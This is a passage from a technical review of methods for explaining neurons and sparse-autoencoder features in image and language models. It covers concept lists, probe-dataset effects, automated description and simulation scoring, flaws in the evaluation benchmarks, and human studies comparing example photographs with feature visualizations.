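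*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) compared the two methods on the last layer of an image classifier. Three-term formulas raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.08. La Rosa and colleagues consider this a small improvement, because longer formulas can raise the score artificially. Most of the formulas joined their terms with OR, which can add overlap without identifying what the cases have in common. "Fence OR radiator" still misses the barcodes and doesn't show that the unit responds to thin vertical bars.

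Both methods also consider only the strongest activations. La Rosa and colleagues instead divided each unit's non-zero activations into five ranges, from weak to strong, and looked for a formula for each range. This would have taken too long with the original search, which needed about an hour per unit. They therefore estimated scores quickly to rule out most candidates, which reduced the number of formulas that needed an exact score from about 40,000 per unit to 129.

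The weakest range of activations had the highest average score, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. But most of its formulas were like "Black OR Blue OR Grey", and the same few recurred across many units. When La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, they got such formulas in every range. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search returns when activations have no particular meaning. Weak activations and common colours both cover large areas, so they presumably overlap a lot by chance, and a formula with a higher score can therefore be less meaningful.

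Ranges of stronger activation gave more informative results. One unit responded to streets in increasingly specific settings as its activation rose. Another had the labels "windmill", "closet" and "amusement park" in different ranges. La Rosa and colleagues read the formulas for 128 units and judged that about 85 percent respond to unrelated concepts somewhere in their full range. Mu and Andreas had found 31 percent when they looked only at the strongest activations. Both figures depend on subjective judgements of which concepts are related, and a unit with five formulas has more chances to look inconsistent than a unit with one. Still, a label that fits the top images may be wrong for most of the images that activate the unit.

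Neither change adds words to the list. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let the user write the list. A segmentation model, a network that divides an image into regions, then assigns each pixel to the best-fitting concept on the list. The search for formulas works as before, but nobody has to outline anything by hand.

Fixed lists of attributes are most useful for specialised networks. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a classifier of bird species, for which they had no suitable human-drawn outlines. When they used human-labelled photographs of everyday scenes instead, the best-matching labels included "pool table" and "car". A list of species, colours and body parts gave much more sensible labels. In a study with 100 participants, the concepts in explanations based on this list scored 4.3 out of 5 for relevance to the task, compared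 with 1.5 for those based on the everyday scenes.

A user can also add missing terms to the list after seeing the results. One unit in a scene classifier was labelled "trade name", but its images suggested that it responded to shop windows, which the list didn't include. After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing concepts, the search included them in the explanation and the overlap increased. Adding a bad term does little harm, since the search ignores terms that don't improve the match. However, somebody still has to think of the right term, and here they did so by looking at example images.

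La Rosa and Gilpin also tested how much the outlines matter by comparing formulas based on human outlines with formulas based on the segmentation model's, using the same images and the same list. In the strongest range of activations, the two versions shared only 56 percent of their labels. Sometimes the model had mislabelled an object, for example by calling vertical tanks arcade machines. More often the two sources categorized objects differently, so that one unit was labelled "CD player" with human outlines and "video player" with the model's. Other units responded to visual patterns that had no name on the list, and La Rosa and Gilpin think segmentation models will have to improve before they can outline such patterns reliably.

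### How the labelled images shape the answer

The choice of images can change a label even when people have drawn all the outlines. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used Network Dissection to label 123 units of a scene classifier, once with each of two image collections from Broden, ADE20K and Pascal. Sixty of the units got very different labels. Unit 239, for instance, was labelled "pool table" with ADE20K and "horse" with Pascal. A label from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 cut-off on the other, which suggests that such units usually don't just respond to both concepts.

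Ramaswamy and colleagues found the same problem with directions in activation space. For each of 32 concepts common in both collections, they trained one direction per collection. Most directions worked well on the collection they were trained on, but the two directions for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A space with hundreds of dimensions has many directions that can pick out the same concept, and which one training produces depends on what else is in the images. They suspect that differences in content caused the mismatch. Dogs, for example, appear in 12 percent of Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of ADE20K images. They recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few labelled collections exist.

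Ramaswamy and colleagues also question whether networks could be using the listed concepts at all. An explanation such as "the network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and bathtub" can be right only if the network can recognise toilets and bathtubs. To test this, they trained simple classifiers for the concepts on the activations of an image network. They scored the classifiers with a version of average precision that adjusts for how common each concept is. The median was 7.6 percent for Broden's concepts, compared with 37.5 percent for the scene classes that researchers use those concepts to explain. The bathroom class scored 43.3 percent, while "toilet" scored 39.9, "shower" 18.8 and "bathtub" 11.1.

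If a network can barely detect bathtubs, it probably doesn't identify bathrooms by them. But part of the gap may come from differences in the amount of data. The scene classifier learned from thousands of photographs of each scene, whereas some concepts in Broden have as few as ten images. A bathtub is also a small part of many pictures, which makes it harder to detect from a summary of the whole image. The result is a good reason to doubt explanations that rely on concepts that are hard to detect, but it doesn't prove that the network lacks them.

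Long lists are also hard for people to use. Broden-based methods may draw on hundreds of concepts, and an explanation of a single prediction can include dozens. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 people to mark which concepts were present in a photograph and then guess which of four classes the network had predicted. They saw how much each concept counted for or against each class. A separate group saw ten example images per class instead.

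| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people found | Correct guesses | Median time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 s |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 s |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 s |
| Example images | – | 60.0% | 11.6 s |

(The percentages of correct guesses for concepts come from the class with the highest score, given the concepts that participants had marked.)

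More concepts made people slower and less thorough without improving their guesses, so the results don't support showing more than eight. Concepts beat example images by at most five percentage points, while individual scores within the groups varied by more than twenty. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a limit of 32 concepts, but they base this number on people's stated preferences. When people could choose between 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts and saw how many predictions each version explained correctly, 82 percent chose 8, 16 or 32.

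### Named concepts in language models

Researchers have recently begun to compare sparse autoencoder features with lists of human concepts also, because the usual technical scores don't test this match directly, as *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out. Some lists for language models have perfect labels, such as whether a word starts with B.

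Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, used this list of 26 letters to examine 36 SAEs for a small version of Gemma 2. For each letter, they looked for the most selective feature that was active on at least 70 percent of the tokens starting with that letter. They found a feature that roughly matched the letter in only 5 percent of the 936 pairs of SAE and letter. Choosing the feature with the best overall match instead gave the same percentage.

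Most of the other features were too broad. In the most common case, the feature covered nearly all of a letter's tokens but was active on 2.7 times as many tokens as the letter has. The feature for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and in general the features were more likely to be active on other tokens if the letter came second. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the SAEs learned something like "the letter near the start". Such a feature may well represent a single concept that is missing from the list, even though it seems to mix several when judged against the alphabet.

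Even that description is only approximate. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write a rule for each feature, then tested the rule on tokens the model had not seen. The rule for B scored 0.93 on those tokens, but its F1 score on the model's whole vocabulary was only 0.55. F1 is high only if a rule accepts most of the right tokens and few wrong ones.

The gap arises because the held-out sample had equal numbers of tokens from each group. Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 tokens, and a rule accepts all of these plus 2 percent of the others. In a sample with 1,000 tokens from each group, the rule wrongly accepts 20 tokens and has an F1 of 0.99. In the whole vocabulary, it wrongly accepts 1,980 tokens, more than the 1,000 it correctly accepts, and F1 falls to 0.50. A balanced test hardly penalises a description for being too broad, so it can make a familiar human concept look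 like a much better match than it is.

Programming languages also provide lists of clearly defined constructs. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) took 188 constructs from Python's grammar and built-in names and measured which neurons in OpenCoder, a code model, respond to them. One set of prompts, for example, uses the word "for" to start a loop, and a second set contains it elsewhere, such as in a comment or a text string. Taking the difference between a neuron's average activations on the two sets removes the effect of the word itself. Wilam divides this difference by the neuron's normal variation on ordinary code, which makes values comparable across neurons. A second draw of prompts shows how much of a result is noise.

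Of the 188 constructs, 169 passed a check that the model processes them through a consistent token. Wilam then compared the 5 percent of neurons that respond most to each construct. The word "for" appears both in loops and in comprehensions, which are compact expressions that build a list. Only about a quarter of the neurons selected for the loop were also selected for comprehensions, compared with 87 percent for two measurements of the same loop and an expected 5 percent for two random sets. A list with a single entry for "for" would therefore have merged two largely different sets of neurons. For 14 of 16 constructs, switching off the selected neurons at the end of training harmed the model's predictions more than switching off the same number of random neurons.

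Like the labels that Ramaswamy and colleagues studied, these measurements depend on the test material. Changing the mix of names and surrounding code shifted a typical result more than twice as far as drawing new prompts from the same mix. Wilam also stresses that the method can measure named constructs but can't discover others. A neuron that responds to none of the 169 may still encode something that the prompts don't contain. Erasing every listed concept and checking what the model can still do may show that the list is incomplete, but it can't identify what the list lacks.

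A third kind of list is the model's own vocabulary. "Lens" methods estimate which tokens an activation makes the model more likely to produce, and rank the vocabulary accordingly. This list has many thousands of entries, but each is a single token. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and to reach it the model should first represent the concept of a black hole. A lens ranked "black" eighth, but that token could equally be the start of "black coffee". Averaging the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't help much, because "hole black" would have the same average.

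Gong and colleagues therefore use the top tokens only as clues. The model completes these tokens into phrases that suit the prompt. The method then inserts each phrase into a fixed, unrelated text and uses the activations that follow it to get a direction for the whole phrase. Finally, it ranks phrases and single tokens together by how well their directions match the original activation.

Gong and colleagues tested their method on five models with 2,400 prompts that each hint at a concept without naming it. The right phrase was among the top ten results for 36.6 percent of the prompts with one underlying lens and 54.5 percent with another. A method that relied on a predefined list of phrases reached 21.7 percent. When they added the right phrase to the candidates by hand, their method ranked it in the top ten for between 80 and 99 percent of the prompts, depending on the model and the lens.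 Most of the method's failures therefore occurred because the right phrase was not among the candidates.

The phrase found also depends heavily on the prompt. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly in 89.9 percent of cases. A phrase could therefore become a candidate because it fits the text rather than because the activation encodes it. The separate scoring step is meant to catch such cases.

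### Taking the list from the model

One can also start from the network's own features and name them afterwards, instead of writing a list and looking for matches in the network. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* by building classifiers from both kinds of list. A concept bottleneck model estimates which concepts on a list are present in an image, then chooses a class from those estimates alone, so its accuracy should fall if the list lacks a concept that matters for the task.

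The network's list came from an SAE trained on an ordinary image classifier. GPT-4.1 proposed a name for a feature based on ten images that activated it strongly and ten that did not. It then labeled up to 1,000 images for whether they contained the named concept, and the new classifier learned the concept from these labels. The rival methods mostly used lists that a language model had written in advance.

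De Santis and colleagues compared the classifiers when about five concepts accounted for nearly all of each decision. On 200 species of birds, the classifier using the list from the network was 73.7 percent accurate, the best rival 69.1 percent and the original classifier 76.7 percent. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of everyday images, the accuracies were 72.2, 62.2 and 76.2 percent, in the same order. Some lists written in advance contained items that no image could show, such as "warm to the touch" and "medical report" in those for photographs of skin lesions.

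The concepts from the network were also easier to learn. For birds, the new classifier's estimates had an average AUC of 90 percent, compared with 62 percent for the best rival method. AUC is the chance that an image with the concept gets a higher estimate than one without it, so guessing would give 50 percent. This result seems to address the complaint that listed concepts are harder to learn than the classes. But each method was tested on its own concepts, and the rival used a different program to mark the images. That program may have been less accurate than GPT-4.1.

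Good accuracy doesn't show that the names are right, either. The original version of one rival method let a concept count as present only in images of the species it belonged to, so learning the concept was nearly the same as learning the species, whatever the concept was called. When De Santis and colleagues gave that method random words as concepts, it needed only one or two per decision to classify birds almost as well as the original network. This is an extreme case of concept leakage. Their own method did better with real concepts than with random words when it used three to five per decision, but the advantage had disappeared by about ten.

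De Santis and colleagues call a feature's name only a hypothesis, so they train new concept estimates on GPT-4.1's marks instead of using the features directly. This makes the classifier's vocabulary more consistent, but a named concept in the new classifier may differ from the feature that inspired it. They add that there is no systematic way to check whether such a classifier has learned the intended concept or relies on something that merely occurs alongside it.

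Zhang and colleagues provide a rough idea of how often names fail. When they asked a language model to describe randomly chosen SAE features, it produced a rule for 79 percent of them, but only 26 percent had a rule that reliably predicted which new tokens would activate the feature.

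## Tests of whether a text description predicts activations

A free-text description of a unit implies predictions about which new inputs will activate it. Researchers can test the description by comparing these predictions with the unit's actual activations, without needing labelled images or a fixed list of concepts. The result depends on the description, the person or model making the predictions, and the inputs tested.

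### How programs write the descriptions

In 2022, Evan Hernandez and colleagues replaced the fixed list of Network Dissection with free text. Their method, MILAN, takes the image regions E where a unit is most active and searches for a description d with high pointwise mutual information:

PMI(d, E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d).

The first term is high if the description d fits those regions. The second term lowers the score of descriptions that would fit almost any image. MILAN needs a captioning model trained on human-written descriptions of image regions.

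CLIP-Dissect, which Tuomas Oikarinen and Tsui-Wei Weng published in 2023, needs no such descriptions. It uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into lists of numbers that are similar if the image and the text match. The user supplies a list of words, such as the 20,000 most common in English, and the program picks the word that best matches the images that activate the unit. The vocabulary is again fixed but much longer, and nobody has to label any images.

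A language model can also write the list. In *Automated Natural Language Explanation of Deep Visual Neurons with Large Models*, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3 which visible features distinguish each class the network can recognise. They then covered small parts of an image one at a time to find which parts the unit's activation depended on, and used CLIP to match those parts with GPT-3's phrases. One unit got the description "a clock face with numbers or markings", which is more specific than most labels. But every phrase came from a question about one of the network's classes, so a unit that responds to something else is unlikely to get a suitable description.

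The text also depends on how much of each image the describing model is given. *Exploiting Text-Image Latent Spaces for the Description of Visual Concepts* (Schmalwasser, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2024) used a method similar to CLIP-Dissect to describe directions in an early layer of an animal classifier. For one direction, whole images led to "underwater", while the most active parts of the images led to "blue". For another, the results were "insects" and "verde", Spanish for "green". The colours are more plausible because an early layer processes only a small part of the image at a time.

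Even with cropped images, the description depends on which crops are chosen. Schmalwasser and colleagues also trained a network to distinguish dark cats from light dogs. For one direction that mattered for cats, whole images produced the description "nightlife". The most active patches in the whole collection produced "ferries", and the most active patches in images with high average activation produced "darkness". They preferred "darkness" because they had expected the network to rely on it, but for most networks nobody knows in advance which features to expect.

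Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, found the same effect with free text. They showed GPT-4o five images that strongly activated a neuron, and it described the neuron's subject as "things related to indoor settings or rooms". When they shaded the images so that only the active parts were clearly visible, the description became "things related to lamps".

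### Simulation scoring

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a way to score such descriptions automatically. They worked with neurons in GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. GPT-4 first reads passages that strongly activate a neuron, together with the neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short description. In a separate step, it sees only the description and some new passages, and predicts the activation on each token. This second step simulates the neuron. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p over all tokens i:

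r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √(Σ (aᵢ − ā)² · Σ (pᵢ − p̄)²).

The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 if there is no linear relation. Doubling all the predictions does not change the correlation, so the simulator only has to get the relative sizes right.

According to OpenAI's summary of the work, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly and GPT-4's descriptions were worse than human-written ones, but over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a description that scored at least 0.8. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its description based on how the neuron responded to them.

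A neuron's description may score low because the description is wrong, the simulator misapplied it, or the neuron responds to several unrelated things. OpenAI adds that a neuron could represent a single concept that people don't understand or have no word for. The score doesn't show which of these is the cause, so a low score is not evidence that language lacks the right words.

### Easy test sets

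High scores can be misleading too, because they depend on the choice of test passages. Bills and colleagues mostly tested each description on five passages that strongly activate the neuron and five random ones.

Suppose a program describes the invented bar unit as "regular patterns". The test has five images with bars, on which the unit's activations are 10, 9, 9, 8 and 8, and five random photographs of faces, food and sky, on which they are 0. (Real tests score each token or image patch, but this example uses whole images to keep the arithmetic short.) A simulator given "regular patterns" predicts 8 for each image with bars and 0 for the others, and so does a simulator given the correct description. If three of the random photographs are replaced with a chessboard, a brick wall and a honeycomb, the unit's activation on them is still 0, but the simulator given "regular patterns" predicts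 8 for each.

| Test images | Score of "regular patterns" | Score of "thin dark vertical bars on a pale background" |
|---|---|---|
| Five with bars, five random | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Five with bars, three with other patterns, two random | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Random sampling will rarely produce the harder test. If one photograph in a hundred shows a regular pattern without bars, five random photographs have about a 5 percent chance of including one.

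Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, measured how easy the real test sets are. In OpenAI's published files, the five strongly activating passages come first. On 400 neurons, a rule that predicts 1 for every token in those five passages and 0 for all other tokens scored 0.227 on average without any description, while GPT-4 scored 0.160 using the descriptions. Knowing which passages activate a neuron is therefore enough to get a typical score, even without knowing which words in them do. The comparison doesn't mean that GPT-4 cheated, because it did not know the order of the passages.

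The descriptions still contributed something. In Chen's test, a different simulator scored 0.197 with the same descriptions and 0.017 with descriptions from other neurons. Chen therefore recommends comparing every score with that of the best rule that ignores the description, and separately reporting how well the predictions match differences in activation within a passage.

Many researchers now use simpler tests with yes-or-no answers. In detection, a language model uses a description to decide whether a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, the model decides whether highlighted tokens in the passage fit the description. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) defends such tests by arguing that telling active from inactive contexts matters more than predicting exact values, because an SAE feature is active in less than 0.01 percent of contexts.

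Yes-or-no tests can also be easy. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, uses ten random passages and four that activate the feature. If none of the random passages activates it, a model that always answers "no" is right 71 percent of the time.

Chen found a flaw in fuzzing scores from Neuronpedia, a public website of features and their descriptions. The program that built the tests highlighted more tokens in passages that did not activate the feature, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in passages that did. A rule that was given the number of tokens highlighted in the inactive passages, and answered "yes" to any other number, was right 96.9 percent of the time, counting both kinds of passage equally. The language models were right 83.8 percent of the time. When Chen removed this clue, the rule's accuracy fell to chance, but the accuracy of the one original model that Chen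 could rerun hardly changed, so that model probably hadn't relied on the clue. Chen does not claim that published rankings of features are wrong.

These tests also don't measure how strongly a feature responds. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) constructs 80 artificial features with strong, medium and zero activations, and gives each a correct description and one that swaps the strong and medium activations. Both descriptions name the same inputs as active, so a yes-or-no test cannot distinguish them.

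### False positives and missed cases

A harder test is to search for cases where a description is wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested the descriptions of 300 neurons, chosen from the roughly 1,700 whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8 in the work by Bills and colleagues. For each neuron, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and put each in a sentence. A phrase that did not activate the neuron counted as a false positive. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that did activate the neuron, and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them, to find cases the description had missed.

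On average, only 64 percent of the phrases that fit a description activated the neuron it described, and the descriptions covered 50 percent of what activated the neurons. One neuron described as responding to days of the week activated on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but not on "Thursday" in another.

Huang and colleagues show how a description that is too broad can get a perfect simulation score. Suppose that a neuron activates only on "2000" and its description is "years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the description predicts is wrong, but the mistake affects the score only if one of the five random passages contains "2001". In Huang and colleagues' own test, about half of the phrases would be "2001".

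Among the 300 neurons, the original scores had a correlation of −0.1 with accuracy on the new test. All 300 scores were between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range makes any correlation hard to detect, so this result doesn't mean that simulation scores are useless. The test is also strict about missed cases, because it counts any activation above zero, including faint ones that a short description would reasonably leave out. The false positives are harder to excuse, since even a faint activation would have counted in the description's favour.

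The wording of the descriptions was also ambiguous. For example, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves it unclear whether the neuron should respond to question marks. More than 30 percent of the descriptions contained the vague phrase "related to". Readers can't ask for clarification as they could in conversation. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for explanations. This would remove the ambiguity, but people who can't read code would lose the main benefit of a description in words.

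### Making images from a description

For image models, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a description for false positives by generating images from it. It runs about 50 of these images through the network and compares the unit's activations with those on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score, AUC, is the chance that a generated image activates the unit more than a control photograph does. The other is the difference between the two average activations, divided by the standard deviation of the control activations.

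Kopf and colleagues checked the method on neurons in the output layers of four classifiers, where the correct description of each neuron is the name of its class. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and randomly chosen class names scored between 0.44 and 0.49, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

They then compared methods for describing units in the second-to-last layer of six networks. CLIP-Dissect scored between 0.78 and 0.95. INVERT, which chooses among the labels of an image collection, scored between 0.73 and 0.96. MILAN scored between 0.44 and 0.65, so some of its descriptions were no better than random ones.

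This result doesn't show that single words describe units better than free text, because INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, the measure used in the test. Class names are also likely to fit units in the second-to-last layer, which is close to the output, and scores tended to be lower in earlier layers. MILAN often wrote vague phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing", although its formula is supposed to discourage phrases that suit any picture. The test favours descriptions that an image generator can easily draw, which puts "nothing" at a disadvantage. Kopf and colleagues reply that a good description should be understandable anyway, which is fair for "nothing" but less so for "white areas".

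CoSy also doesn't test whether a unit responds to images that its description leaves out. If someone described the bar unit as "white garden fence with dark gaps", most of the generated images would probably activate it, and the description would score about as well as the correct one. The unit's responses to barcodes and radiators would hardly affect the score unless the control set contained many of them. A description that is too narrow is therefore likely to score well, although CoSy can detect one that is too broad.

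*SAEExplainer* (2026) applies a similar test to language models, using generated sentences instead of images. A description passes if its generated sentences activate the feature more on average than neutral sentences do. This test is lenient enough that "furniture" would presumably pass as a description of a feature that responds only to chairs.

### Simulation scoring for image features

In September 2026, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted simulation scoring to SAEs trained on image models. Since the simulator is a language model, they first turned the images into text. They divided each image into a 4 × 4 grid of patches, and a captioning model described the textures, shapes and colours in each patch. For each SAE feature, they gave a second model, from Google's Gemma family, the captions and patch activations for five images that strongly activated the feature, and it described in a sentence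 what the feature responds to. They then gave the same model this sentence and the captions of ten new images, five with strong activations and five random, and it predicted the activation in all 160 patches. The score is again the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

Chiaburu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of SAE design, image model and image collection, and the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. When they shuffled the captions in one combination, the average fell from 0.35 to about zero, so the predictions depended on the captions' content.

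One of their examples shows that a description can score well while leaving something out. Gemma described a feature as responding to "green vegetation". In the captions it was given, a patch of blue and white sky had an activation of 6, higher than the 5 for a grassy field. The description didn't mention sky but still scored 0.76.

Translating images into captions adds another source of error, because neither the describing model nor the simulator can use anything the captions omit. If the captions mention feathers but not which way they point, no description based on them can include the direction. Xu and colleagues avoided captions by using a segmentation model as the simulator. It finds the parts of an image that match the description and predicts 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Their descriptions of neurons that respond mainly to images scored only 0.16 on average. But they tested these descriptions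 only on strongly activating images, so the simulator had to find the right place in each image and couldn't raise its score by recognising random images as irrelevant.

Chiaburu and colleagues also compared their simulator, Gemma, with people, using one feature that responds to tree branches and one that responds to water. Participants looked at five images with the activations marked, wrote down what the feature responds to, and then rated the patches of ten new images as 0, 1 or 2. Sixteen participants remained after the researchers excluded people whose descriptions were missing or very unspecific. Gemma's predictions correlated better with the real activations than people's did. Its correlation was 0.66 for branches and 0.88 for water, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63.

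On the 14 of 20 images for which the researchers could calculate both accuracies, Gemma's accuracy and the participants' accuracy had a correlation of 0.62, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87. This supports the claim that images that were hard for people also tended to be hard for Gemma. Chiaburu and colleagues go further and take it as evidence that their score reflects explanation quality as people perceive it. Testing whether people understand high-scoring features better than low-scoring ones would require many more than two features, including some with low scores.

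None of the study's six technical measures of SAEs correlated strongly (at least 0.6, positive or negative) with the simulation score. According to the abstract, the measures don't correlate with one another either, but three pairs did. Two of these correlations had the opposite sign from what was expected. For example, sparser SAEs had dictionaries with more similar directions, whereas the theory behind SAEs predicts that sparse features and distinct directions go together. But sparsity hardly varied within each of the three SAE designs, so this result mostly reflects differences between those designs and may not hold for others.

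The monosemanticity score, one of the technical measures, is meant to measure how similar the images that activate a feature are, but Chiaburu and colleagues define it as an average over all pairs of images, including those that don't activate the feature. A feature that is fully active on 1 percent of the images scores only about 0.0001, even if those images are identical. The score's weak correlation with the simulation score may therefore be partly due to how often features are active. The technical measures are poor substitutes for testing a description, but this doesn't show that the simulation score is a good measure of what people understand.

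### Scoring features without a description

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to including any text description in the test. They consider a feature interpretable if a person can tell which inputs activate it, even if its meaning can't be put briefly into words. Their main test is to find, among five short passages, the one that doesn't activate a feature. Highlights mark the activating tokens in the other four passages and random tokens in the intruder.

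Paulo and Belrose tried the intruder test on 56 features of a small language model, serving as the human participants themselves. They found the intruder 65 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance, and 78 percent of the time when the other four passages came from the strongest tenth of activations. For a third of the features, they were right more than 80 percent of the time. They also scored the same features with other methods.

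| Score | Uses a description? | Correlation with people's success at finding the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Language model finds the intruder | No | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | Yes | 0.69 |
| Detection | Yes | 0.50 |
| Similarity between whole passages | No | 0.48 |

The text-based scores agree with people less than a language model does when it performs the same task as those people. This might be because some features are easy to recognise from examples but hard to describe, or because the tasks differ. Fuzzing and detection both rely on descriptions, yet their scores had a correlation of only 0.71, so differences between the tasks could explain much of the gap. Detection, for instance, doesn't highlight any tokens. Showing that examples can convey something words can't would require finding features that have clear examples but still can't be described after a serious attempt.

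Example-only scores are also vulnerable to easy tests. Someone who sees four fences and a dog will pick the dog, whether they think the bar unit responds to fences, wood, gardens or vertical bars. In the test by Paulo and Belrose, the random highlighting may have revealed the intruder even to someone who had no idea what the other passages had in common. Their score shows that a feature's examples form a recognisable group, whereas a text score also depends on someone having identified what defines that group. If the examples score well but the description scores badly, it is worth trying to write a better description.

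### Prediction without use

A description that predicts all of a neuron's activations may still not explain how the model uses the neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might cause the model to capitalize the next word, or it might be used to count sentences. The description "full stops" would predict its activations equally well in either case.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that the model uses for the concept named. To illustrate the method, they imagine recording the values of some neurons while a model processes "The year after 2000 is" and inserting those values while it processes "The year after 2023 is". If the neurons encode the year, the model should now answer 2001. In their experiments, they applied this procedure to tasks about numbers, verbs, times and places, choosing neurons whose descriptions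 matched the concept. On most tasks, though not those about numbers, these neurons had no more effect than randomly chosen ones.

Neurons chosen by how closely their activations tracked the relevant words had a much larger effect. In the first layer, the best fifth of neurons accounted for 80 percent of the whole layer's effect. Some of the failure may therefore be due to inaccurate descriptions. But Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron altered the model's answer, so a description of one neuron would at best cover a small part of what the model uses.

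Single units can matter more in image classifiers. Zhao and colleagues switched off a unit described as "a dip or spread made from mashed avocado", and the network's accuracy on photographs of guacamole fell by 84 percent. The network clearly needs this unit to recognise guacamole, but the result doesn't confirm the description, because accuracy would fall just as much if the unit responded to a lumpy green texture or to green food in a bowl.

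## Experiments with people who see example images

A set of example images makes no explicit prediction that a program could check. Researchers can instead test whether people who have seen the images know what else will activate a unit. Barez and colleagues define the usefulness of an explanation in this sense as

P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | without explanation).

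The second term matters because people can sometimes guess right without knowing anything about the unit.

### Photographs and synthetic images as explanations

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on units inside a network instead of its outputs. The network was GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception V1. On one side of the screen, participants saw nine reference images that strongly activate a unit, and on the other side nine that activate it weakly. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's activation range, and participants had to choose the one that activates the unit strongly. The reference images were photographs in some trials and, in others, synthetic images made with the method of Olah and colleagues.

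| References | Correct with photographs | Correct with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Nine strong and nine weak (10 participants) | 92% | 82% |
| Nine strong and nine weak (23 participants) | 91% | 72% |
| One strong (23 participants) | 73% | 64% |

Without reference images, people's accuracy was close to the 50 percent expected by chance, so in the first experiment the photographs raised it by about 42 percentage points and the synthetic images by about 32. People were also more confident with photographs and answered almost four seconds faster. Borowski and colleagues had included the photographs only as a baseline and were surprised that the photographs did better.

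People who had worked with such networks were no better at the task than people who hadn't. Accuracy was only slightly higher for units that looked especially easy to interpret than for randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The test images were photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Borowski and colleagues argue that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural images. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether synthetic images would be more helpful for predicting responses to unusual inputs, such as drawings. Borowski and colleagues also point out that they made the test as easy as possible, so the percentages are closer to an upper limit than to what to expect in practice.

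### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

If a unit's top photographs all show a fence behind a flower bed, a viewer can't tell from them whether the unit responds to the fence or the flowers. A synthetic image should make this clear, because the optimisation is supposed to add only what raises the activation.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering a different part. They placed one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the unit more. In the garden photograph, someone who understood the invented bar unit would pick the copy with the square over the flowers.

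Fifty people did this without any references and were right 60 percent of the time. Another fifty saw nine synthetic images and were right 67 percent of the time. Three more groups, who saw photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, were right 66 to 67 percent of the time. Each kind of explanation raised accuracy by only about seven points, and synthetic images were no better than the others at showing what causes an activation.

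Two simple rules did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered was right 63 percent of the time, and so was choosing the copy in which the square hides less contrast. People without references may well have used such rules.

The blurred photographs showed participants exactly which part of each reference mattered but didn't help more than ordinary ones, so distracting backgrounds can't have been the only difficulty. The task itself was also hard. The two copies sometimes activated the unit almost equally, and people tended to do better when the difference was larger. Two of the researchers, who knew the task well, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the other participants. Such a hard test may also hide real differences between explanations, so the results are better evidence that none of them helped much than that they were equally good.

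### Larger models and less extreme photographs

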